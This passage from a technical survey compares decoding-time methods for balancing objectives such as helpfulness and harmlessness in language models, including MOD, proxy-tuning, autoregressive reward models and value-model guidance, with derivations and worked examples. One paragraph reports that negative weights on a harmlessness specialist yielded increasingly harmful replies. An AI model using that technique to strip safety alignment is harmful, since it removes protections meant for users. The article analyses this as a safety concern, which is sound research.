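Log-probabilities are rewards on a shifted scale, so averaging them also averages the rewards. C leads A by 0.29 in the averaged logs, which equals its lead in weighted reward (log 4 − log 3). Averaging the probabilities loses this difference in reward. A keeps most of its 0.64 from the helpful model, although the harmless model gives it a probability near zero, and C comes last. Forward KL leads to a harmonic mean, which penalises disagreement between the models even more heavily and gives C a probability of 0.53 in this example.

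Experiments on combining language models in general support the same conclusion. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), averaging the models' probabilities could not outperform the individual models, while combinations that favour agreement improved accuracy more reliably. The paper also uses sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of unfinished replies instead of committing to one token at a time, and repeatedly shifts computation to those that look most promising as whole replies. For the combinations that favour agreement, approximating the distribution over whole replies more closely also improved task performance.

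Shi and colleagues describe a simpler search that keeps several candidate replies, but their reported experiments keep only one. With this greedy decoding, the reply changes in jumps as the preference vector varies. In the three-reply example, it would be C for every weighting near the middle and then switch to A or B. Sampling from the combined logits would change the proportions of the three replies gradually.

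Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that, because greedy decoding gives them no sampling policy, they cannot directly measure how far MOD strays from the reference model. They offer example replies instead. Kim and colleagues likewise decoded greedily and measured reward without the KL term. A high score could therefore come with a large departure from the reference model, which the KL penalty is supposed to limit.

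The weights must sum to one, but they can be negative. With weights (2, −1), the score is π_1²/π_2, which is higher where the second specialist gives low probability. Shi and colleagues got increasingly harmful replies by putting negative weights on a harmlessness specialist, while merging the models under the more extreme weights produced only a repeated word. The harmful replies are strong evidence that a specialist's predictions encode its reward, and they are also a safety problem for anyone who publishes such a specialist.

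### When the specialists are imperfect

The derivation treats each specialist as the exact optimum for its reward. Theorem 4 limits the damage when this is false. Let p_i be the exact optimum for objective i and π_i the model that training produced. L is the largest difference between log p_i(y|x) and log π_i(y|x) for any specialist, prompt or reply. C is an upper limit on KL(π_ref‖π_i) and KL(π_ref‖p_i), so it grows when alignment takes probability away from replies that the reference often writes. Writing V for the reward minus the KL penalty, divided by β, and V* for its highest possible value, the theorem states

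V* − V ≤ 2 exp(C) · L

Perfect specialists have L = 0 and lose nothing. For a real model, L is hard to keep small because it depends on the single worst reply, which may never have come up in training. Log-probability errors also accumulate over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token in the same direction adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, making the reply's probability wrong by a factor of about 7. The bound also grows exponentially with C, from 5.4L when C is 1 to about 297L when C is 5.

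Shi and colleagues expect C to be small because training penalises distance from the reference and people usually stop it early. However, training limits KL(π_i‖π_ref), while the theorem uses KL(π_ref‖π_i). Suppose the reference refuses a request half the time and the specialist refuses it 999 times in 1,000. Then KL(π_i‖π_ref) is 0.69, close to its maximum in this case, while KL(π_ref‖π_i) is 2.76 and would keep growing if the specialist answered even less often.

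The three-reply example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the helpful specialist gives C half the probability it should, 0.14 instead of 0.29, and divides the rest between A and B in the old ratio. L is then 0.69 and the bound is about 2.2, but the actual loss at equal weights is 0.02. Even the untrained reference is only 0.01 short of the optimum. The error still changes the outcome, because C drops to 0.30 while A and B rise to 0.35 each, so a greedy decoder would never choose C. A compromise depends on how accurately each specialist scores replies it would rarely produce.

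Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited to the tabular case, which treats a policy as a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for every reply. In a neural network, replies share parameters, so training on some replies changes the probabilities of others. They also acknowledge that using a formula for whole replies to choose one token at a time may lower quality.

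### Checking the approximation against retraining

A direct check on token-by-token mixing is to retrain a model for the requested setting and compare. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, did this for a single reward, with the strength of the penalty as the setting. Their method, DeRa, came before MOD. It starts from the observation that a model aligned with penalty β and its reference determine the optimal model for any other penalty β/λ:

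π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ

For each token, DeRa adds λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits, and samples from the result. A λ of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the aligned model, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the aligned model.

The researchers aligned a T5-Large summariser with β = 0.1, used DeRa to imitate penalties between 0.2 and 0.01, and compared the results with models trained separately at those penalties. A PaLM 2 model judged summaries of 1,000 posts, and DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates, even with λ above 1. The researchers also measured how often each model gave the summary people preferred a higher average log-probability per token than the one they rejected. On this measure, the gap between DeRa and the retrained models grew as λ increased. In an example with the chat model Zephyr-7B,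 λ = 1 produced a firm warning against making a fake credit card, while the text at λ = 10 began to lose coherence.

With ordinary preference vectors, MOD interpolates between its specialist models, and the approximation did well in that range in the DeRa tests. Negative weights make MOD extrapolate beyond that range. The DeRa tests mixed a model only with its own starting point, so they do not show how well the approximation works when two rewards conflict.

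Liu, Guo and colleagues had nevertheless worked out the case of several rewards in an appendix. With a coefficient λ_i for each, the target is

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 − λ_1 − … − λ_M) · π_1(y|x)^(λ_1) × … × π_M(y|x)^(λ_M)

This formula becomes MOD's reverse-KL rule when the coefficients sum to one. Shi and colleagues credit DeRa with proposing a special case of their method, to which they add the wider family of penalties, the theorems and the multi-objective experiments. The older formula also gives the user a second control, because the ratio between the coefficients sets the balance and their sum sets the overall strength of alignment. In the three-reply example, coefficients of (1, 1) raise C from 0.40 to 0.47, the same as halving β. This second control requires running the reference model too.

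### What the specialists must have in common

Rewarded soups requires specialists with the same architecture and starting point, while MOD requires only that the models share a tokenizer. The tokenizer divides text into tokens, and sharing it ensures that each position in the models' lists of logits refers to the same token. Shi and colleagues used MOD to mix a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, whose weights cannot be averaged with those of the smaller model. Specialists that do share an architecture can be adapters on one base model. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) ran MOD this way in its tests, with two adapters and two passes through the network for each token.

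The guarantee still depends on a shared reference and a shared β. If specialist i has its own reference ρ_i and its own β_i, the mix is

π_1^(w_1) × … × π_M^(w_M) ∝ ρ_1^(w_1) × … × ρ_M^(w_M) · exp(w_1R_1/β_1 + … + w_MR_M/β_M)

This is still an optimal policy, but for a blend of the references and for rewards weighted by w_i/β_i. Someone who downloads two specialist models and gives them equal weights may get a very unequal mixture and have no way of knowing. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) classifies MOD as applying fixed weights to log-probabilities without normalising them. Its own method compares candidate continuations one step at a time and normalises each adapter's scores before combining them.

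The coding model raises a further doubt because it learned by imitating examples, with no reward. Shi and colleagues assume that such training implicitly maximised some reward under a KL penalty. One can always construct such a reward by taking β times the log of the tuned model's probability divided by the untuned model's. But this reward may favour the style of the examples as much as working code.

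Models no longer have to share a tokenizer for their predictions to be mixed. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes how to convert each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit of text that all models share. The experiments used the difference between a tuned and an untuned 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model to steer Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family. The combination consistently outperformed both Llama alone and the small tuned model.

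### Steering a large model with small specialists

Mixing large specialists means training several large models. For a test with a 65-billion-parameter model, *UniARM* (2026) considered only methods that train small guide models, citing the "prohibitive cost of training multiple 65B models". Shi and colleagues offer a cheaper variant of MOD. The provider leaves the large model untouched, trains one specialist per objective from a small model, and chooses the token with the highest

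s_large + w_1 s_1 + … + w_M s_M − s_small

where each s is a model's logit for the token, s_1 to s_M belong to the small specialists, and s_small to the small model before tuning. Since the weights sum to one, the last M + 1 terms are the weighted differences between the tuned and untuned small models, which represent the rewards divided by β. The large model therefore takes over the role of the reference policy. Each token requires a pass through the large model and M + 1 small ones.

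Mixing models' predictions goes back to work on single objectives. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) added what a small model had learned in fine-tuning to a large untuned one, and achieved most of the gain in factual accuracy that fine-tuning the large model would give. It also adjusted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training.

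In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the approach more widely and called it proxy-tuning. They steered the untuned Llama-2-70B with the difference between the tuned and untuned 7B versions, then compared the steered model with Meta's tuned 70B model. Proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models on average, but the results varied widely.

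| Test | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Tuned 70B | Tuned 7B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate (%) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems, accuracy (%) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| Toxic replies (%; lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, informative and true (%) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |

The steered model nearly matched the tuned one at following instructions and beat it on misleading questions. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights alone preserves more of its knowledge. In arithmetic, proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap. When a 7B model trained on code steered a 13B model, the steered model often did worse than the 7B model alone. It solved 65.7% of one set of programming problems within ten attempts, compared with 68.9% for the 7B model and 78.6% for a 13B model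 trained directly on code.

These results suggest that small specialists transfer behaviours, such as refusing or following instructions, more readily than skills. They therefore suit objectives like harmlessness and humour better than correctness in mathematics or code. There is less evidence for handling several objectives at once, because Shi and colleagues derive the multi-objective version but report no experiment on it.

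Adding the small models' differences to a frozen large model is close to guidance. The method in *Merge and Guide* (2025) goes further, using explicit and implicit value models to change a base model's logits directly.

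## The case for guiding one frozen model

The small specialists in that last variant of MOD are complete language models that could each answer a user alone, while guidance only needs its small models to score possible next tokens. One large model generates every reply with the same weights, and each request can include its own preference vector.

Guiding a frozen model suits a provider that can run a large model but cannot afford to fine-tune it. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) trained a guide with 7 billion parameters, used it to steer Tulu 2, an open instruction-following model, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compared the results with preference-trained versions of Tulu 2 at each size. On 805 test instructions, guidance closed more than 70% of the gap between the plain and preference-trained 70B models, measured by win rate against the 7B Tulu 2. When the opponent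 was GPT-4, it closed about half of the gap, or 60% after a correction for the length of replies. The researchers left mathematics and code to later work, and guidance may well have the same weakness there as proxy-tuning.

### Why scores for finished replies mislead halfway

An ordinary reward model learns only from comparisons of finished replies, which don't determine its score for a text that stops mid-sentence. A guide has to score such unfinished texts, because it must choose between "I can" and "I can't" before the rest of the reply is written.

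Even an accurate score for the text so far would not account for what comes next. A reply that begins "That depends on" could turn out useful or evasive, according to how the frozen model tends to continue it. Carleton and colleagues raise this objection to ARGS (2024), which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished replies. When Xu and colleagues ran ARGS on long replies at its default strength of 1.5, it produced gibberish, and they had to lower the strength to 0.4. They suspect the cause was inaccurate scores for partial replies.

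A direct remedy is to have the frozen model finish the reply after each candidate token, so that the reward model scores finished texts. Transfer-Q (2024) does this for ten candidates at every step, which is slow. To save time, its implementation generates only 20 more tokens per candidate, so the reward model often still scores unfinished text. The two main remedies instead train a guide to score unfinished text.

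### Autoregressive reward models

Xu and colleagues build the guide from a language model. Their autoregressive reward model (ARM) defines the reward of a reply as the log-probability that a trainable language model π_r assigns to it, which is a sum over tokens:

r(x,y) = log π_r(y|x) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t|x, y_<t)

Each term is the reward for one token given the text before it, so a partial reply has a well-defined score at every point. The training data are the usual pairs of finished replies, with y⁺ the one that people preferred and y⁻ the other. Training minimises

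−E log σ( β_r log π_r(y⁺|x) − β_r log π_r(y⁻|x) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning, and β_r is a constant that the developer chooses. An ordinary reward model has the same loss, with its single number in place of β_r log π_r.

The labels don't show which word made a reply better, but because a reply's score is the sum of its token scores, the model has to spread the credit over tokens. Xu and colleagues trained an ARM for harmlessness and used it to score two answers about dealing with people who disagree. It gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" in one answer and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in the other.

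For M objectives, the provider trains one ARM per objective and samples each token from

π(y_t|x, y_<t) ∝ π_base(y_t|x, y_<t) × Π_i π_r^(i)(y_t|x, y_<t)^(w_i/β)

Here π_base is the frozen model, and the product runs over the objectives. One pass through each guide scores the whole vocabulary. GPT-4 judged responses to 300 prompts in a test where a 7B model guided by a single ARM beat the same model guided by ARGS in 65% of comparisons and lost in 26%. Against Transfer-Q, it won 66% and lost 28%. It performed about as well as a model fine-tuned on the same data by direct preference optimisation (DPO), winning 48% and losing 45%.

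Log-probabilities look like a restrictive form for a reward, since they are never positive and the probabilities must sum to one. Xu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the restriction costs nothing. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards rank replies to a prompt in the same way and have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. Given any reward r, define

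r̂(x,y) = log( exp r(x,y) / Σ_z exp r(x,z) )

where z runs over all possible replies. The fraction is a probability distribution over replies, so r̂ has the required form. It differs from r by log Σ_z exp r(x,z), which doesn't depend on y, so the two are equivalent. Each class contains only one such reward. If two log-probabilities differ by f(x), then π_1 = π_2 exp f(x), and because both distributions sum to one, f(x) must be zero.

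The theorem covers whole replies, whereas the decoding rule picks one token at a time, and the two can give different results. Suppose a user wants a joke, humour is the only objective and β = 1. The frozen model starts with a stock opening half the time and a risky one half the time. The stock opening always leads to a mild joke with a reward of 1. After the risky opening, nine jokes in ten are not funny and earn 0, and one in ten is very funny and earns 3. The exact solution gives the risky opening a probability of 0.52.

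A perfect ARM gives the mild, flat and very funny jokes probabilities proportional to exp(1), exp(0) and exp(3), or 2.7, 1 and 20.1. The risky opening therefore gets a probability of 0.89, and multiplying by the frozen model's probabilities doesn't change this because that model splits evenly between the openings. The ARM gives the very funny ending full weight even though the frozen model rarely writes it. Guidance gets a higher average reward than the exact solution (1.95 compared with 1.55), but it moves so far from the frozen model that its value after the KL penalty is lower (0.72 compared with 1.03).

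The ARM makes this error because its loss contains no base model. DPO uses nearly the same loss but divides each probability by that of a fixed reference model. Leaving out the reference is also useful because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it lets an ARM guide different base models, including larger ones.

Guides trained with different values of β_r distort the balance between objectives, as specialists trained with different values of β do. A perfectly trained ARM has log π_r equal to the reward divided by β_r, plus a constant, so the effective KL penalty is β × β_r. To test helpfulness against harmlessness, Xu and colleagues used a β_r of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. With equal coefficients, the formula implies that a unit of harmlessness reward counts 50 times as much as a unit of helpfulness reward. Yet they let the harmlessness coefficient rise to 5, keeping the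 helpfulness coefficient plus 0.2 times the harmlessness coefficient equal to 1. After one epoch of training, the guides were evidently too far from a perfect fit for the formula to predict the relative weight of the two rewards.

### Value models

A value model predicts the final reward from an unfinished reply. To train one, the developer has the frozen model write replies to many prompts and scores each finished reply with an ordinary reward model. The value model V then learns to predict that final score from every partial version of the reply, by minimising

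E Σ_t ( V(x, y_≤t) − R(x,y) )²

where y_≤t is the reply up to and including token t. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, train their value models with this loss, which comes from an earlier method called FUDGE. The prediction with the smallest squared error is an average, so V estimates the mean reward of the replies that the frozen model would go on to write.

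This makes a value model depend on the particular frozen model it was trained to guide. If the provider replaces that model with one that continues text differently, the averages the value model learned may be wrong. Training a value model also requires a reward model and generated replies, whereas an ARM can learn directly from preference pairs.

Controlled decoding (2023) and value augmented sampling (2024) established steering with such values. According to Carleton and colleagues, both use the frozen model's values to approximate the best next-token distribution under a KL penalty. A value model that returns one number per run would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary, so value augmented sampling scores only the tokens most likely under the frozen model.

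MAVIS, the method of Carleton and colleagues, extends this to several objectives. At each step it takes the k most likely tokens under the frozen model, appends each one to the text so far, and has the value model for every objective score the result. It combines the scores for candidate a with the preference weights, multiplies the token's original probability by the exponential, and samples from

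π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp( (1/β) Σ_m w_m V_m(s, a) )

where s is the prompt and the text so far, and V_m(s, a) is the value for objective m after adding a. (Carleton and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL penalty, so the factor in their algorithm is exp(β Σ λ_m V_m), with λ as the preference vector.) Tokens outside the top k get a probability of zero, however good they might be for the user. A value model could instead return a score for every token at once, but Carleton and colleagues suspect that this is much harder to learn from limited data.

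### Rare good paths

Values learned from the frozen model's own replies are systematically flawed because they estimate how good a reply will be if the model finishes it unaided, although the guide will help at every later step. An opening that usually leads to a poor reply but occasionally to an excellent one gets a low average value, even if guidance could reach the excellent one most of the time.

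In the joke example, the average reward is 1 after the stock opening and 0.3 after the risky one. Guidance by these values gives the risky opening a probability of 0.33, although the exact solution gives it 0.52. The correct value allows for the later help:

V*(s) = β log E[ exp(R/β) ]

with the average taken over the frozen model's continuations of s. The exponential gives the rare high reward much more influence, and the value of the risky opening becomes log(0.9 + 0.1e³) = 1.07.

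Q# (2025) estimates this quantity by learning the whole distribution of rewards that the frozen model's continuations earn. Carleton and colleagues object that the estimate depends on replies the frozen model seldom writes. If a good ending appears in one reply in ten, its probability is easy to learn, but if it appears in one in 100,000, the training data would probably not contain it.

MAVIS therefore retrains its value models on guided replies. The first round of training uses replies from the frozen model alone. The resulting value model then guides the frozen model as it generates new replies, and training continues on those. With guidance, the very funny ending follows the risky opening 69% of the time instead of 10%, so that ending is common in the new data.

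| Source of the scores | Stock opening | Risky opening | Probability of the risky opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model without guidance | – | – | 0.50 |
| Exact solution | 1 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| Perfect ARM | −2.17 | −0.12 | 0.89 |
| Values from the frozen model's replies | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Values from guided replies, minus the KL cost | 1 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| Values from guided replies, with no KL cost | 1 | 2.07 | 0.74 |

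One round of retraining gives the exact answer here because a joke has only two steps. Longer replies can need more rounds. The last two rows differ because reaching the funny ending that often means departing from the frozen model, and a value without a deduction for this departure is too high. In MAVIS the deduction is optional, and the developer adjusts its strength separately to keep the divergence below a chosen level.

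Carleton and colleagues collect the data in trees. The current policy generates several continuations of random length from each prompt, then several continuations of each of those, until the replies are complete. The reward model scores the finished replies, and every earlier point in the tree receives the average score of its branches. Averaging several endings gives a less noisy target than the single ending used in the FUDGE loss. All the value models can share the replies from the first round, since only the scores differ between objectives. Later rounds need separate replies, because each value model has by then guided the frozen model towards its own objective.

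Their Theorem 1 proves that repeating the process never lowers the value of the guided policy. The theorem assumes exact values for every state and a discounted process with no fixed end, so it supports the design but guarantees nothing about a small network trained on samples.

Carleton and colleagues used value models based on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to guide Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion. They compared guidance towards single objectives with PPO fine-tuning, and guidance earned a higher average reward in eight of ten cases, mostly at a similar or lower KL divergence. The helpfulness guide for the 7B model took four rounds, and the humour guide took two. The researchers added rounds until guidance scored above the fine-tuned models on the test prompts, so the comparison somewhat favours MAVIS. It still shows that a small guide can raise a frozen model's reward about as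 much as fine-tuning can.

### What goes wrong when values are added

Retraining causes a difficulty when there are several objectives. The frozen model's average scores on separate objectives can be combined directly. If its replies average 1.1 on helpfulness and 1.1 on harmlessness, they average 1.1 on an equal mixture of the two. Values that allow for later guidance cannot be combined this way, because each one assumes that the guidance will serve its objective alone.

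To see the effect, suppose that the blunt answer A and the refusal B share an opening, after which the frozen model is equally likely to write either. The careful answer C has a different opening. With β = 1 and equal weights, C should have a probability of 0.40.

| Values | Opening shared by A and B | Opening of C | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values for the equal mixture | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.40 |
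| Averages over the frozen model's replies, added up | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.40 |
| Best value for each objective alone, added up | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The shared opening has a high helpfulness value because guidance could steer the reply to A, and an equally high harmlessness value because guidance could steer it to B. No reply can be both A and B, so the sum is too high, and the compromise loses probability to an opening that leads to one extreme or the other. By Hölder's inequality, the weighted sum of the separate best values is never below the best value for the mixture, so any error is an overestimate.

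Simple averages therefore undervalue rare good endings. Fully retrained values overvalue conflicting ones, and this error matters most for users who want an even balance of opposed qualities, the users multi-objective methods are meant to serve. Carleton and colleagues nevertheless report better trade-offs from MAVIS than from merging or mixing, so the error may be small on their tasks, or the other methods may have errors of similar size.

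### One guide for each objective or one for all

Developers can train each guide independently, like the specialists in rewarded soups. But *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that every guide has to run for every token, and that guides trained separately may conflict when the system adds their scores, so that the replies do not match the requested balance.

Their preference-aware ARM, or PARM, is a single guide that takes the preference vector as an input. A guide may have billions of parameters and the vector only two or three numbers, so the question is how the numbers should change the parameters. Lin and colleagues add a small square matrix in the middle of a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix θ_0, the guide uses

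θ(w) = θ_0 + s ( B_1 W_1 A_1 + B_2 W_2(w) A_2 )

where s is a fixed scaling factor. The matrices A and B are thin, as in ordinary LoRA. The first product is the same for every user and can learn what the objectives have in common. In the second, a linear layer computes the entries of W_2 from the preference vector. Lin and colleagues made W_1 and W_2 four by four, so for two objectives the linear layer turns two numbers into sixteen. The adapter is almost exactly as large as one ordinary adapter of rank 8, whatever the number of objectives.

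Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a preference vector w at random and compute θ(w).
2. For each objective i, draw a batch of pairs with preference labels for that objective, and compute the ARM loss with parameters θ(w).
3. Multiply each loss by w_i, add them up, and update the matrices and the linear layer.

Lin and colleagues argue that the middle matrix makes the adapter more expressive. With A and B fixed at rank r, the products BWA span a space of r² dimensions, compared with r dimensions if W has to be diagonal. For any single preference vector, the middle matrix adds nothing, because BW has the same shape as B and ordinary LoRA could have learned it directly. The middle matrix helps only by varying the adapter between users, and that variation is limited because W_2 is a linear function of the preference vector. With two objectives, θ(w) moves along a straight line from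 the guide for pure helpfulness to the guide for pure harmlessness. PARM therefore merges weights inside the guide and trains jointly along the whole line, much as LambdaMix trains the adapters of the model that writes the replies.

Joint training also changes the training target. Adding the log-probabilities of separate ARMs adds their rewards, as the exact solution requires, whereas PARM's loss averages the judges' votes. Suppose that judges of helpfulness prefer the first of two replies 99% of the time, and judges of harmlessness prefer the second 60% of the time. The first reply's reward is then 4.60 higher on helpfulness and 0.41 lower on harmlessness, so with equal weights it should lead by 2.09. But PARM's loss is lowest when the first reply's predicted chance of winning equals the average vote, (0.99 + 0.40)/2 ≈ 0.70, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.82. Averaging the votes greatly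 shrinks a strong preference on one objective when the preference on the other is weak. In theory, perfectly trained separate guides therefore represent the requested mixture of rewards better than a perfectly trained PARM.

The experiments still favoured PARM. Lin and colleagues guided Alpaca-7B at eleven balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. On the area measure that Karouzos and Aletras used for LambdaMix, PARM scored 113.4 and separate ARMs scored 99.3. Averaged over the eleven balances, PARM's weighted reward was 2.59, compared with 0.80 for separate ARMs. Some of this gap may come from calibration. Lin and colleagues trained both separate guides with a β_r of 0.01 and used weights that summed to one, whereas Xu and colleagues used a different β_r for each guide and a five-to-one exchange rate. When *UniARM* repeated the comparison with a shorter reply limit, the weighted rewards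 were 2.75 and 1.78, so PARM's lead was about half as large.

*UniARM* keeps the single guide but changes how the preference vector acts on it. The paper's criticism of PARM is that the shared and the preference-dependent parts both extract features from the text, and that these features can become entangled. In UniARM, only the shared part reads the text. For an input vector h, a layer with original weights W_0 first computes the shared features

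h′ = (W_0 + B_1 W_1 A_1) h

The preference vector then rescales and shifts them:

h″ = (1 + γ(w)) ⊙ h′ + δ(w)

Here ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. To obtain γ and δ, the system converts a short description of each objective into a vector, averages these vectors using the preference weights, and passes the average through two small adapters that share their thin matrices. A feature that matters for harmlessness can thus grow or shrink with the weight on harmlessness, but no part of the network detects that feature separately. Since γ and δ are linear in the weights, each layer of this guide also interpolates linearly between its single-objective settings.

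UniARM also adds a second term to the loss. Reward models score both replies in a pair on every objective, and the preference vector combines the scores into one overall label, which the guide also learns to predict. Because the label depends on the size of the scores, this term partly corrects the averaging of votes. In the test with Alpaca-7B, replacing PARM's adapter raised the area from 109.0 to 123.5 and the weighted reward from 2.75 to 3.23. Adding the overall label raised them further, to 129.2 and 3.58. The gain depended on the shared features, since a version with only the rescaling and shifting, at the same total rank, reached an area of just 99.5. Open-source reward models supplied the training labels, and reward models also scored the tests, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to the models that did the scoring.

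Carleton and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of guide, MAVIS and PARM, on the same frozen Alpaca-7B is less decisive. MAVIS earned 36% more helpfulness reward when the user wanted only helpfulness, and 22% more harmlessness reward when the user wanted only harmlessness, at similar or lower KL divergence. When the two objectives had equal weights, a large language model judge preferred MAVIS's replies in only 52% of 200 comparisons, which is close to a tie. Adding separately trained values is also least reliable at equal weights.

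### Choosing the weights by the worst-served objective

All these methods need a preference vector, but a provider may not have one, or may want a guarantee that no objective falls too low. Son and colleagues' robust multi-objective decoding sets the weights automatically. The frozen model proposes K candidate blocks of several tokens each, and a value model V_m for each objective m scores every block. Starting from equal weights w_m, the system repeatedly adjusts them to minimise log E[exp((1/β) Σ_m w_m V_m)], where the average is over the frozen model's blocks and is estimated from the candidates. This moves weight towards the objectives with the lowest predicted values. The block with the highest weighted value is added to the reply, and the process repeats. In the underlying theory, the weights and the policy are players in a game, with the weights minimising the weighted value and the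 policy maximising it after a KL penalty. A strong penalty keeps the weights spread out, while a weak one puts most of the weight on a single objective. The value models are trained on the frozen model's own replies, so they too underrate blocks from which that model rarely reaches a good ending, and the method can only choose from the K candidates. It also compares raw scores to decide which objective is worst served. A harmlessness model whose scores run from −10 to 0 would therefore attract most of the weight next to a helpfulness model whose scores run from 0 to 10, even if every reply were perfectly safe.

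## When guidance and mixing are the same computation

An autoregressive reward model (ARM) is a language model, so a system guided by ARMs draws each token from a product of language models' predictions. MOD does the same with its specialists, a similarity Xu and colleagues note when deriving their decoding rule. The two methods therefore differ partly in where they store knowledge. Each MOD specialist encodes both general language ability and one objective, while guidance leaves language to the frozen model and encodes only the objective in the guide.

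### Three products of language models

Each decoding rule raises several models' next-token probabilities to some power and multiplies them. The table lists the powers.

| Rule | Large frozen model | Model for objective i | Small untuned model | Sum of the powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | – | w_i | – | 1 |
| MOD, weak-to-strong variant | 1 | w_i | −1 | 1 |
| ARM guidance | 1 | w_i/β | – | 1 + 1/β |

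Every MOD specialist contains the reference model's knowledge of language, and because the weights sum to one, the product contains it exactly once. In the weak-to-strong variant, the power of −1 is a division that removes the small model's knowledge of language, and the large frozen model's knowledge replaces it. ARM guidance also includes the large model but has no such division, which is correct only if the guide contains no knowledge of language that needs removing.

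Before training changes any of the tuned models, MOD returns the reference model, and the weak-to-strong variant returns the large frozen model. ARM guidance with β = 1 and a guide copied from the frozen model squares the frozen model's probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up with 0.69 and 0.31 after normalization. This makes the text more predictable even before the guide has been trained on any preferences. In Xu and colleagues' test on general preferences, the guide and the frozen model started from the same LLaMA-7B checkpoint, and the guide was trained for one epoch through an adapter, so some of this sharpening probably remained.

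### The ARM loss and the DPO loss

DPO, one of the methods that can produce a MOD specialist, minimises

−E log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Deleting both π_ref terms from the DPO loss and writing β_r for β gives the ARM loss. The terms would also cancel if the reference gave every reply the same probability, so training an ARM is equivalent to DPO with a uniform reference. With perfect training, the DPO model's reply probabilities are proportional to π_ref exp(R/β) and the ARM's to exp(R/β_r). If β and β_r are equal, multiplying the ARM's whole-reply probabilities by the reference's and normalizing gives the DPO model.

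Dividing a finished policy by its reference recovers that factor. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) divides a DPO model's token probabilities by those of the supervised model it started from, and picks the token with the highest ratio. The stated reason for removing the reference is that even a perfectly aligned policy can favour a reply with a lower reward because the reference favoured it. But the KL penalty is meant to have that effect, and following the ratio alone abandons the penalty. The method therefore considers only tokens that are plausible under the DPO model. Without this filter, it could pick a token whose probability rose from one in 100 million to one in a million, because the ratio would be 100.

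An ARM's token scores do take the rest of the reply into account. Xu and colleagues cite a result that the ARM's log-probabilities are advantages if people judge replies by how far each falls short of the best available choices. An advantage measures how much a token changes the expected outcome under the best later choices. However, the result concerns a policy that maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of randomness, which again amounts to using a uniform reference. A perfect ARM's scores therefore give every possible continuation equal prior weight, whether or not the frozen model would write it.

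Taken literally, this would make a perfect ARM a poor guide, because almost all possible continuations are gibberish. Trained ARMs work, presumably because they fall short of this ideal. They start as language models and train on fluent replies, so they keep much of their knowledge of which continuations are likely. That would place a trained ARM somewhere between a pure reward and a DPO specialist, but Xu and colleagues did not measure where.

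### Ideal specialists contain ideal values

For value guidance the match with mixing is exact, provided that the models are perfect. The best value of an unfinished text s for objective i is V*_i(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R_i/β)], where the average is over the reference model's continuations. A perfect specialist gives all the replies that begin with s a total probability proportional to π_ref(s|x) exp(V*_i(s)/β). Dividing the total for s plus a token a by the total for s gives the specialist's next-token probability:

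π_i(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (V*_i(s,a) − V*_i(s))/β )

Now raise each specialist to the power w_i and multiply. As in the identity for whole replies, the powers of π_ref combine into a single π_ref. V*_i(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves

π_1(a|s)^(w_1) × … × π_M(a|s)^(w_M) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp( (w_1V*_1(s,a) + … + w_MV*_M(s,a))/β )

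The left-hand side is MOD's rule, and the right-hand side is the rule Carleton and colleagues use in MAVIS. If the two systems share a reference model and β, are trained perfectly, and don't restrict the vocabulary, they give identical next-token probabilities for every prompt and preference vector.

### The error they share

The previous section showed that adding each objective's best value overestimates openings that lead to conflicting replies. The identity means that MOD makes the same mistake, although it never computes a value. The exact value of the weighted reward is

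V*_w(s) = β log E_ref[exp((w_1R_1 + … + w_MR_M)/β)]

and the weighted sum of the separate values exceeds it by

−β log Σ_z π_1(z|s)^(w_1) × … × π_M(z|s)^(w_M)

where z runs over all the ways to finish the reply. The sum inside the logarithm measures how much the specialists' continuations overlap. It is 1 if they would all finish the text in the same way, so the error is zero, and it approaches 0 as their continuations diverge.

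This example reuses the blunt answer A, the refusal B and the careful answer C, with exponentiated rewards of (9, 1, 4) for helpfulness and (1, 9, 4) for harmlessness, β = 1 and equal weights. This time the reference model starts with token P or token Q with equal probability. P leads to A or B with equal probability, and Q always leads to C.

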